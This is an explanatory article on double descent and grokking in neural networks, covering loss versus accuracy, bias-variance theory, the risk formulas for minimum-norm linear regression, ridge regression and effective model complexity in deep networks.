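# Double descent, grokking and the non-monotonic phases of neural network training

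## What training and test curves measure

Double descent and grokking are two patterns in how neural networks perform on new examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these values until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Double descent and grokking both depart from what most people who train networks expect, which is that performance on new examples will improve for a while and then level off or decline as the network starts to pick up chance details of its training data.

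In double descent, the error on new examples falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the network grows or trains for longer. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where a model and its training procedure can only just fit all the training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019). In grokking, a network starts to perform well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. In the first reported case, described in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small network fitted its training equations within 1,000 steps but had almost no success on equations it had not seen until about step 100,000.

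### Error, accuracy and loss

Researchers split the labelled data into a training set, which they use to train the network, and a test set, which they keep for checking it. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used throughout this literature, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Training error is the share of mistakes on the training set, test error is the share of mistakes on the test set, and accuracy is the share of correct answers. A network generalises if it does well on the test set. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy, which is called chance level.

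Training minimises a loss, a smooth penalty for being wrong or unsure, because it cannot work on accuracy directly. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers, so accuracy doesn't show which way to move them. In classification, the network assigns a probability to every possible label, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right label. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) derives this formula for the case of one right answer per example.

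Loss and accuracy can come apart. Take four test images and two possible labels, so that an answer is correct when the right label has a probability above one half:

| Moment in training | Probability on the right label, image by image | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | 75% | 0.61 |
| Later | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.45 | 75% | 0.28 |
| Later still | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 75% | 1.16 |

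The loss more than halves and then quadruples, while accuracy stays the same. In the last row, nearly all of the loss comes from one confident mistake.

Test loss and test error can also move in opposite directions in real training. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with a hundred classes. Test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, but high confidence increases the loss on test images that it gets wrong. A claim that test performance "got worse" therefore means little without knowing which quantity was measured. In the division experiment of Power and colleagues, the loss on held-out equations rose from about step 100 to about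 step 100,000 and then fell, while accuracy stayed near chance for most of that time.

### Steps, epochs and the usual interventions

Nearly all networks learn by some variant of gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss

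Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives the standard form, in which each update uses only a small subset of the data, called a mini-batch. Each update is a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. Researchers tend to measure training in epochs when studying double descent and in steps when studying grokking, so durations are hard to compare at a glance.

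Weight decay is one of several regularisers, which are measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. In addition to the usual update, each training step shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion, regardless of the data. A weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing its size. Power and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1 in most of their runs, so decay shrank each weight by a thousandth per step. A weight that has no effect on the loss would fall to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps and to nearly zero in 10,000.

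In early stopping, the researcher tracks the error on held-out data during training and keeps the network from the point where that error was lowest. This requires a third set of data, usually called a validation set, because a test set used to choose the stopping point will make the network look better than it is. (Some papers on grokking call their only held-out set the validation set.) The benefit varies. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network on ImageNet, over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with weight decay as the only regulariser. Its test accuracy peaked at 72.6% and had fallen to 67.2% by the end of training. On CIFAR-10 they saw no gain from stopping early. The method also assumes that once the error starts to rise, it will keep rising. Researchers who stop at the first minimum will miss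 any second descent, and they will miss any later grokking if they stop while the accuracy curve is flat.

Label noise means wrong labels in the training set. Real data contain some, and experimenters often add more on purpose. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues replaced the correct label with a random incorrect one at a set probability. At 15%, about 7,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are mislabelled. They drew the wrong labels once and kept them for the whole run, so a truck labelled "frog" had that label in every epoch and the network could memorise it. Even a flawless classifier scores an error of 15% against test labels with 15% noise, so two graphs of the same experiment can show different test errors depending on whether the test labels are noisy.

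### The U-shaped curve

Statisticians had a theory of how test error should depend on the size of a model long before anyone spoke of double descent. Imagine collecting many training sets from the same source and fitting a fresh model to each. For any given input the models' predictions will scatter. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average. For squared error, the expected error splits exactly:

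expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The noise term is randomness in the data that no model could predict. Suppose the true value is 10 and there is no noise. A rigid model fitted to three different training sets predicts 6, 7 and 8. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0.7, for a total error of 9.7. A more flexible model predicts 7, 9 and 11, for a total error of 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. A very flexible model predicts 5, 10 and 15. It is right on average, but its variance brings its total error to 16.7. Error falls and then rises as flexibility grows, which gives the textbook U-shaped curve. Models on the left side of the curve underfit, meaning they miss real structure, while models on the right side overfit, meaning they fit chance features of one training set. The practical advice was to look for the model at the bottom of the U.

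Splitting error into bias and variance is a mathematical identity, but the trade-off between them is an empirical claim, because variance does not have to rise when bias falls. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traced the idea of a trade-off back to at least 1952 and found good evidence for it in several older methods, such as prediction from the nearest known examples. For neural networks, the evidence was weak from the start. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, whose 1992 paper made the trade-off famous in machine learning, saw variance dip in their largest networks and attributed this to convergence problems. When Neal measured bias and variance in networks of increasing width, both fell, although some of the graphs show a hump in variance at small widths, roughly where the double descent peak would be expected. The clean split holds for squared error, but cross-entropy and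 the number of mistakes do not divide as neatly.

### Fitting everything and still predicting well

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, so its training error is zero. On the classical U-shaped curve of test error, this is the most extreme overfitting. Belkin and colleagues quote a standard textbook as saying that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

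Zhang and colleagues showed that this fits neural networks badly. They trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. The network had about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for every training image. It reached 100% training accuracy and between 86% and 89% test accuracy, depending on which regularisers were used. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings, training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy was 9.8%, about the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

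The training procedure can reach functions complex enough to fit 50,000 random labels, so a restriction to simple functions cannot explain why a network with so many parameters generalises. The network's capacity alone cannot explain it, because the same network, trained the same way, memorises random labels but generalises when the labels follow a pattern. Weight decay cannot explain it either, since it changed test accuracy by less than half a percentage point in this network.

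*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the older theory does not help here. The theory guarantees good predictions by guaranteeing a small gap between training and test error, and this guarantee weakens as the class of possible models grows richer. Suppose the data are noisy and even the best possible predictor errs on a fraction q of cases. An interpolating model then has zero training error and a test error of at least q, so the gap is at least q however much data one collects. Such a model may still predict well without contradicting the theory, whose guarantees cover the worst case, but the theory does not explain why it does. This success is usually called "benign overfitting". Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because overfitting already implies bad predictions.

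The most common explanation for why models that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well is that gradient descent tends to settle on a simple set of weights among the many that fit. One version of this has been proved for linear models, where gradient descent started from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). It is less clear that the small norm is what makes the predictions good. Zhang and colleagues fitted a collection of handwritten digits perfectly with and without a preprocessing step. Preprocessing halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual model to good prediction, and that talk of "simplicity" has obscured the lack of a proof.

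In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson reproduces both benign overfitting and double descent with simple linear models. He argues that generalisation never needed rethinking, because a model can be very flexible and still have a soft preference for some solutions over others. The linear examples show that neither effect is peculiar to neural networks, but not which preference a given deep network has or where it comes from.

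### One point per model, one curve per run

Graphs of test error come with two quite different horizontal axes, and readers often confuse them.

Some curves plot error against model size. The experimenter trains perhaps twenty networks of increasing width, each from scratch, and plots the error of each at the end of training. A peak means that a network of that size ends up worse than slightly smaller and larger ones. The curve doesn't show how any one network changed during training.

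The axis can instead be training time, in which case the curve comes from measuring a single network repeatedly during one run. A peak then means that the network's error rose and later fell.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured how test error varies with both network size and training time. They trained an 18-layer image network at many widths for up to 4,000 epochs. Their results at the final epoch give a plot of test error against size, and their results at a single width give a plot against time. The two plots can have different shapes, and each depends on which epoch or width is chosen. For instance, the plot against size may look different if every network stops after 100 epochs. Double descent can appear in either plot, while grokking, as first reported, occurs over training time.

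Plots of grokking usually show training steps on a logarithmic axis, so the interval from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 is as wide as the interval from step 100 to step 1,000. A rise that looks sudden on such a plot may have taken several hundred thousand steps.

### Representation and readout

All these curves are computed from a network's final answers, so they don't show how it reached them. Much of the later research studies what happens inside the network, and to follow it, it helps to divide a network into two parts. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of internal features, called the representation. The last layer, called the readout, combines those features into an answer.

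A very small network shows the difference. It takes one number x and computes two features, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), so the input 3 becomes (3, 0) and the input −3 becomes (0, 3). The readout multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Readout weights of 1 and 1 give the absolute value of x, while weights of 1 and −1 recover x itself from the same features. If the second feature is removed, every negative input becomes 0, and no readout weight can distinguish −3 from −5 unless the remaining feature also changes.

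Belkin and colleagues used networks of this form, with many more features, for the simplest of their experiments. They drew the features at random, froze them and fitted only the readout. Ordinary training adjusts both the features and the readout, though sometimes only slightly. Lavie and colleagues describe two regimes. In lazy training, the features barely change from their random starting point, and the network learns almost entirely by recombining them. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. Which regime a very wide network falls into depends on the scale of its initial weights, the learning rate and the width.

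An accuracy curve cannot distinguish changes in a network's features from changes in its readout. Accuracy may stay flat while the features change a great deal, if the readout does not yet turn those changes into different answers. It may also jump because of a small change in the readout, long after the useful features have formed.

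## Why test error peaks when a model can only just fit its data

The peak at the interpolation threshold is easiest to understand in a model whose features stay fixed, because fitting the readout is then ordinary linear regression, and in simple cases the expected test error has an exact formula. Belkin and colleagues ran their cleanest experiment on such a model. They converted 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into random Fourier features, which are waves of random direction and frequency evaluated at each image's pixel values. They then fitted the coefficients by least squares. Where many sets of coefficients fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm, known as the minimum-norm solution.

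As the number of features grew, test error followed the U-shaped curve described in textbooks, then rose sharply to a peak at 10,000 features, one for each training image. There the model fitted every training digit but could not classify new ones. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. The norm of the coefficients also peaked at 10,000 features. The curves had the same shape for photographs, house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts.

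They also trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer, adjusting all its weights, on 4,000 of the digits. With H hidden units, each unit has 784 pixel weights and a constant, and each of the ten outputs has H weights and a constant:

parameters = 785H + 10(H + 1) = 795H + 10

Each image supplies ten target numbers, a 1 for the right digit and a 0 for each of the others, so the network has 40,000 numbers to fit. It has 39,760 parameters with 50 hidden units and 40,555 with 51, and test error peaked at about that size. The same count works for the random-feature model, which has 100,000 targets and 10,000 features with ten coefficients each. ImageNet has about a million images and a thousand classes, so by this count it would need a network of about a billion parameters.

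The evidence from the trained network is less clean than that from random features. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the weights of a smaller one, so that training error would fall steadily with size. Above it, they started from random weights, so the procedure changed right where the peak appeared. When they used random weights for every network, the results varied more, but the peak was still visible.

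They attribute the second descent to larger models having more ways to fit the same data, some of them smoother. To illustrate this, they fitted two curves that pass through the same ten points, using random features of the max(x, 0) type. With 40 features, the curve was jagged and its coefficients had a norm of about 695, adjusted for the number of features. With 4,000 features, the curve was much smoother and the adjusted norm was about 159.

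The earliest known reports of peaks like these date from 1989 and concern linear models. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) also cites work by Manfred Opper from 1995 and 2001. Belkin and colleagues suggest that most researchers missed the pattern because classical statistics used a small, fixed set of features, and because regularisation and early stopping flatten the peak.

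### The error formula in linear regression

Suppose each example has p features, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Its label is the sum of the features, weighted by the true coefficients, plus random noise. The squares of the true coefficients sum to r² (the signal), and the noise has variance s². There are n training examples, and g = p/n is the number of parameters per example. The excess risk is the expected squared gap between the model's prediction for a new example and that example's noise-free label. With these features, it equals the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones.

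Below the threshold, where g is less than 1, least squares has a single solution. Without noise it would recover the true coefficients exactly, so all the error comes from noise. Each feature's n training values form a vector. A linear combination of the other p − 1 features can match part of this vector, and only the remainder can be used to estimate the feature's own coefficient. The remainder has a squared length of about n − p, so the estimated coefficient has a variance of about s²/(n − p). Summing the variances of all p coefficients gives s²p/(n − p), or s²g/(1 − g).

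Above the threshold, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. The minimum-norm solution uses only directions that occur in the training examples. These span n of the p dimensions, so on average the solution captures a share n/p of the signal and misses the rest, r²(1 − 1/g). The noise term follows from the earlier argument with examples and features swapped, which gives s²n/(p − n), or s²/(g − 1). Together:

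excess risk = s²g/(1 − g) for g < 1

excess risk = r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g > 1

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, proved that the risk converges to these values as n and p grow in proportion. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25 the formula gives:

| Parameters per example (g) | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
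|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

At g = 1 the risk is infinite. The two models nearest the threshold do worse than a model that ignores the data and always predicts zero, which would have an excess risk of 1.

The second descent reaches its lowest risk, 0.75, at g = 2, and the risk then climbs back towards 1. Every model with g below 0.75 has a lower risk, which approaches zero as g does. In this setting, the second descent can never reach a lower risk than the first, whatever the values of r² and s², because even a small model contains every feature that matters. Raising g only spreads the same signal over more coefficients, which the model must estimate from the same number of examples.

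Hastie and colleagues' formula for the squared norm gives 3.41 at g = 1.1, 0.75 at g = 2 and 0.13 at g = 10. The norm falls throughout this range, but the risk rises after g = 2 because the fitted coefficients shrink towards zero and capture less of the signal. A small norm therefore helps while the noise term dominates, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions.

The formula also implies that extra data can make a model's predictions worse. Nakkiran fixed the number of features at 1,000, with a signal of 1 and noise of variance 0.01, and varied the number of examples. The excess risk is 0.19 with 900 examples, 1.00 with 990 and 0.10 with 1,100. Simulations averaged over 50 trials agreed closely with the theory.

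### How a little noise becomes a large error

The blow-up comes from directions in which the training data barely vary. For example, suppose there are two training examples with two features each. The first has feature values 1 and 0, the second has 1 and 0.1, and both true coefficients are 1, so the correct labels are 1 and 1.1. If noise raises the second label to 1.2, the only perfect fit has coefficients 1 and 2. The label error of 0.1 causes a coefficient error of 1 because only the second coefficient can change to fit it, and that coefficient is multiplied by just 0.1.

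Mathematicians describe this with singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its separate directions. Fitting the labels undoes the stretching, so it divides by these factors. The example's feature matrix has singular values of about 1.42 and 0.07, so fitting multiplies noise in the second direction by about 14.

If we add a third feature, irrelevant to the truth, with the value 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, the minimum-norm fit to the noisy labels has coefficients of about 1, 0.02 and 0.2. The noise now shifts the coefficients by only 0.1 in total, because a small coefficient on the new feature is enough to fit it. But the second coefficient is now almost 0, when its true value is 1. Adding the feature has reduced the fitted noise and increased the missed signal, as the right half of the formula describes.

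Small singular values are bound to appear near the threshold. Nakkiran explains this by adding one example at a time. With 1,000 features and 999 examples, a further random example lies almost entirely within the span of the others, and only about a thousandth of its squared length points in a new direction. To fit its label exactly, the model needs a very large coefficient in that direction. With only 100 examples, about nine tenths of the new example's squared length would be new, and a modest coefficient would be enough. With many more examples than features, the data cover every direction many times over and the noise averages out.

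### When the larger model does win

Belkin and colleagues found that large models had lower test error than the best small ones. This cannot happen in the simplest linear model, but Hastie and colleagues identified two changes to that model that make it possible.

The first is to leave relevant features out of small models. In practice nobody knows the right features, and adding more features brings a model closer to the truth. A small model cannot predict the part of the label that depends on the missing features, and it fits that part as if it were noise. Suppose the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + g), again with r² = 1 and s² = 0.25. Every model below the threshold then has an excess risk above 1, which is worse than predicting zero. The best model has about 5.8 parameters per example and an excess risk of 0.94. The gain is small, and the risk still rises again for very large models.

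The second change is to make each feature a weak, noisy measurement of a few hidden variables (20 in one version) that determine the label. Each new feature adds a little information about these variables, and the measurement errors average out as features accumulate. Past the threshold, the risk then falls steadily and is lowest with infinitely many features, which is much closer to what experimenters see in neural networks.

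*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) analyzes a related case in which the noise level determines whether the best model is below or past the threshold. The model estimates a long list of random coefficients from a random subset of measurements and sets every coefficient it leaves out to zero. With no noise and 80% of the measurements available, the best model past the threshold has an error of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the best model below it. According to the paper's formulas, the best model below the threshold has the lower error once the noise has more energy than the signal, but that model fits no coefficients and predicts zero.

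It is less certain how far this applies to real networks. Hastie and colleagues proved that their simplest formula also holds for features computed by a random one-layer network, given a suitable activation function. They connect their results to trained networks only in the lazy regime, and warn that learning the features could change the behaviour significantly.

### Ridge regression and the vanishing peak

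All of these models fit the training data as closely as they can. Ridge regression fits the data less closely because it adds a penalty, λ times the squared norm of the coefficients, to the average squared training error. Least squares divides by a singular value σ, while ridge multiplies by σ/(σ² + nλ) instead. In the example with two features, setting nλ to 0.1 cuts the amplification of noise in the weak direction from 14 to 0.67, but in the strong direction only from 0.71 to 0.67.

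In the simplest linear model, Hastie and colleagues showed that the best penalty is λ = s²g/r². It grows with the noise and the number of parameters per example, and shrinks as the signal gets stronger. With this penalty, the five models in the table have excess risks of 0.18, 0.35, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.92. The peak is gone, and the risk rises smoothly with g. Nobody knows r² and s² in advance, but they proved that leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the prediction for each example after fitting the model to the others, finds an equally good penalty in the limit of large data.

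A penalty can also change which model size is best. When small models lack relevant features, the best-tuned ridge model has g close to 1, where the unpenalised model performs worst. The threshold is therefore a bad size for a model that has to fit every label exactly, but not for models in general. In the version with hidden variables, however, very large models do best with no penalty, because the measurement errors in their many features already have the same effect.

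### Whether parameters are the right thing to count

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object to plotting test error against model size alone. They re-ran the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues used models other than neural networks, and found that in each one something besides size changes at the peak.

Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions and makes one prediction at each end point, or leaf. Belkin and colleagues enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data and could grow no further, then averaged increasing numbers of full-sized trees. They described this combined measure of capacity as a hybrid. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves gave a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve, while adding trees only lowered the error.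 The double descent curve appeared only when they joined the two, and they could move or remove the first peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

In linear regression, the switch is hidden in the minimum-norm solution. Curth and colleagues proved that, when there are more features than training examples, this solution makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step compresses all the features into n combinations without looking at the labels, where n is the number of examples. The second fits n coefficients to those combinations by least squares. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stops growing at n, and further features only improve the combinations. By controlling the two steps separately, Curth and colleagues moved the peak away from the threshold and produced curves with several peaks. They also proposed a measure of how many parameters a model effectively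 uses when it predicts for new inputs. When they plotted test error against this measure, the double descent curves took roughly the traditional U shape.

This is a good argument against reading the peak as a law about parameter counts, but the peak still appears when features are added one by one and the minimum-norm fit is used, at the place and height that the formula predicts. The two accounts also agree on the mechanism. As features accumulate, each of the n combinations tends to capture more variation, so the small singular values grow and noise distorts the fit less. Curth and colleagues restrict their case to methods other than deep learning. Their analysis does not explain why a neural network should show a peak as it is made wider, because there is no visible point at which one kind of growth gives way to another.

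Wilson's position paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* accepts double descent as real and denies that it needs new theory. The main tool is an old type of guarantee that depends on the particular solution a model has found, and not on everything the model could have fitted. Before seeing the data, one assigns every possible solution h a prior weight P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for error rates between 0 and 1:

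test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A natural choice gives more weight to solutions that fit into a smaller file. If a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 95% confidence its test error exceeds its training error by at most 26 percentage points. This bound doesn't depend on how many parameters the network had before compression, so a large network that fits the data well and compresses well can have a better guarantee than a smaller one. This is compatible with a second descent.

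However, the inequality gives only an upper limit on the error, so a solution that does not compress might still predict well despite its poor guarantee. The inequality also does not determine where test error will peak or how high the peak will be, or explain why training should arrive at compressible solutions. Wilson does regard representation learning as relatively distinctive to deep networks, and the linear examples leave it out by design.

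### One fit or an average of many

The ridge result also has a Bayesian interpretation that helps with both gaps. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over coefficients. It updates the prior with the data and predicts by averaging over all the coefficients that remain plausible. If the prior is a bell curve with total variance r², this average is exactly the ridge solution with the best penalty. A Bayesian average therefore achieves the smooth sequence from 0.18 to 0.92 on the same data, and the peak comes from relying on a single perfect fit.

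*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tests for the same gap in neural networks. It uses data compression theory, in which worse predictions mean longer codes, to derive an upper bound on the excess test loss. One term in the bound is the extra loss from using a single trained network instead of a Bayesian average. To estimate this term, Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. They approximated the average with eight further training runs per width, adding random noise at each step so that the weights moved among plausible values. Test loss showed the usual peak for the ordinary networks but no pronounced peak for the average.

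They then made all the training labels random. The best possible prediction is now a probability of one tenth for every class, which gives a cross-entropy of 2.303. A network of any width can produce this prediction by setting its last layer to zero, so none of the error comes from a network being too small to express the right answer. At a width near the threshold, the ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 and the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303, so almost the entire peak came from confident predictions that the data did not support.

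The comparison changes two things at once, because the noisy runs also used a prior that favours small weights. Averaging ordinary networks partly tests whether averaging alone explains the improvement. With 20% label noise, test error still rose between two widths near the threshold when Cheng and Spiegel averaged a few networks, but fell when they averaged 32 or more. With fully random labels, the loss still rose when they averaged 16. So averaging accounts for part of the improvement, and the prior may well account for some of the rest.

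Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, use the prior to explain why very large models can predict well even though Bayesian model comparison penalises extra parameters and so should favour small models. They argue that the penalty governs the choice between models, whereas the quality of a large model's predictions depends on the prior over its coefficients. To illustrate double descent, they fitted polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine wave. Degree 5 was about right. The error peaked around degree 20, where there are as many coefficients as points, and fell again beyond degree 30. They conclude that one can skip the search for the best degree and "get a good model for free". The example doesn't fully support this, because they report only that degree 50 beats degree 20, not that it matches degree 5.

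### Two peaks on one curve

In plain linear regression, the number of parameters equals the number of input dimensions, so it is impossible to tell which one determines where test error peaks. The two numbers differ in a neural network. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) separated their effects by varying the number of training examples in noisy regression tasks, using both a random-feature model and small trained networks. When the noise was strong enough, test loss peaked once where the number of examples equalled the number of input dimensions, and again where it roughly equalled the number of parameters. They called this pattern triple descent, though they acknowledge that the loss often does not fall before the first peak.

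The peak where the number of training examples equals the number of input dimensions comes only from fitting noise in the labels. A regularisation penalty hardly affects it, because the nonlinear part of the network already has a similar effect. The peak where the number of examples equals the number of parameters also depends on the random starting weights, so it appears even when the labels have no noise. Either a penalty or averaging over several networks can suppress it. This second peak appears much later in training, because the directions that cause it have small singular values and gradient descent learns slowly in them.

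## Double descent in deep networks: model size, training time and amount of data

The number of coefficients in a linear model determines how many examples it can fit, but deep networks have no such fixed limit. A network that fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images after a few hundred epochs will fit far fewer after five, and it fits correct labels more easily than wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore looked for the peak in test error at the point where the network and its training procedure together can barely fit the data.

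### Effective model complexity

By a training procedure they mean anything that takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classifier. That covers the architecture, the optimiser (the variant of gradient descent), the number of steps and any regulariser. The effective model complexity of a procedure T is the largest number of examples that it can fit, on average, with a training error of at most ε:

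EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n random examples ≤ ε }

"Deep Double Descent" sets ε to 0.1, so a procedure fits a training set if it gets at least 90% of the labels right. Wrong labels lower the effective model complexity because they make the data harder to fit, while longer training raises it. Older measures of capacity, such as the ability to fit random labels, don't depend on the real labels or on training time.

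Here is an invented example. A network of fixed size has 10,000 training images. To find its effective model complexity after 5 epochs, we train fresh copies for 5 epochs on sets of different sizes and note the largest set on which the average training error stays within 10%. Then we repeat this for longer runs:

| Epochs of training | Effective model complexity | Compared with the 10,000 images |
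|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | far too low to fit them |
| 50 | 7,000 | too low |
| 150 | 10,000 | just enough |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | capacity to spare |

The network has the same number of parameters throughout training, but it crosses the interpolation threshold at epoch 150. With 40,000 training images, it would not cross the threshold until epoch 1,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that the effect of raising a training procedure's effective model complexity depends on how that complexity compares with n, the number of training examples. If it is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than n, any change to the procedure that raises it will lower the test error. If the two are about equal, which they call the critical regime, raising it may either lower or raise the test error. Under this hypothesis, the rising half of the textbook U-shaped curve has to lie in the critical regime,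 because greater complexity lowers the error on either side of it.

### Wider networks

Most of their evidence comes from ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. They varied its width, the number of filters in the first group of layers, up to the usual 64. Training ran without weight decay for 4,000 epochs, or about 1.6 million steps. On CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, test error fell as the networks grew, rose to a peak at the size where they could only just fit the training set, and then fell again. More label noise made the peak more prominent.

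On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 curve had only a plateau near the threshold. On CIFAR-100, the curves for ResNet18 and a simpler five-layer network both had a peak even without added noise. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) also saw the CIFAR-100 peak and attributed it to harder data, since each class has only 500 training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 has some label noise even when none is added. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) left it out of their experiments because it contains many more wrong or ambiguous labels than CIFAR-10.

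Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that randomness in the labels is essential. If the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complex for any network in the experiment to learn, a perfect classifier would exist, but the networks would behave exactly as they do with random noise. On this view, label noise is a convenient way to create structure that the model cannot capture, much like the missing features in the linear models of Hastie and colleagues.

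The best evidence for the hypothesis is that the peak moves when the threshold moves. Adding label noise, adding training examples, and training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image all make the training set harder to fit, and each shifted the peak towards wider networks. Nakkiran and colleagues also kept the size of the network fixed and varied the strength of weight decay from 0 to 0.1. The results looked much like those for varying width, and counting parameters would not have predicted any of these findings.

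Like Belkin and colleagues, they attribute the second descent to larger networks having more ways to fit the data. They suggest that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, so having to fit wrong labels makes it predict badly on other inputs. To support this, they had five networks vote on each test image. Voting helped most near the threshold, as one would expect if the errors there depend on chance differences between training runs. They consider the full mechanism in deep networks an open question.

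Gamba and colleagues measured how steeply the loss changed when they slightly altered each training image. The loss was most sensitive at the threshold and much less so in wider networks. The widest networks confidently gave the wrong label to a whole range of altered copies of a mislabelled image. These results contradict a common picture, taken from fitting curves to points, in which a large model follows the true pattern and makes a narrow spike to reach each wrong label.

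If so, the second descent should come from test images unlike the mislabelled ones. To check, Gamba and colleagues changed 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes and left the other 80 unchanged. Test error showed double descent on the untouched classes but not on the corrupted ones. A large network can therefore improve on average while still making errors where its training labels were wrong.

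### More data, worse predictions

Extra training data can increase test error in deep networks as well as linear models. More examples lower the curve of test error against model size overall, but they also shift its peak toward larger models. A model that could easily fit the smaller dataset may therefore be at the interpolation threshold for the larger one.

Nakkiran and colleagues saw this with transformers trained to translate German into English, without added label noise. They compared training sets of 4,000 and 18,000 sentences. The larger set gave a lower test loss at most model sizes but a higher one at some intermediate sizes. The effect was milder in image classification. For some sizes of a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, training on two or even four times as many images brought no improvement, although extra images did help much smaller and much larger networks.

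These results are for networks trained to the end. When Nakkiran and colleagues evaluated each translation model at the best point in its training run, more data always lowered the loss, and they knew of no setting where more data hurt models chosen this way. For translation, they also used per-token loss instead of error rate, so a tolerance of 0.1 has a different meaning there than it does for images.

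### How much the hypothesis predicts

Nakkiran and colleagues call their hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to choose ε and no definition of "sufficiently" smaller or larger. The width of the critical interval also depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand.

The choice of ε matters because the same value marks different stages of training at different noise levels. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, a network that has learned every correct label and none of the wrong ones has a training error of 5%, so it is within a 10% tolerance before it has memorised any noise. If 20% are wrong, it has to memorise half of the wrong labels first. The choice of ε may also affect whether a result fits the hypothesis. When Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18s on cropped and flipped images, test error peaked at a smaller width than the one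 at which training error reached zero. They suspect that their steps in width were too coarse, but a tolerance of 10% would also have put the threshold at a smaller width.

Effective model complexity also has to be measured by training. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured it directly by training a network on a few examples, then retraining from scratch on more, until repeated attempts failed to reach 100% training accuracy. Unlike Nakkiran and colleagues, they made sure that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, so their figures exclude the effect of stopping training earlier.

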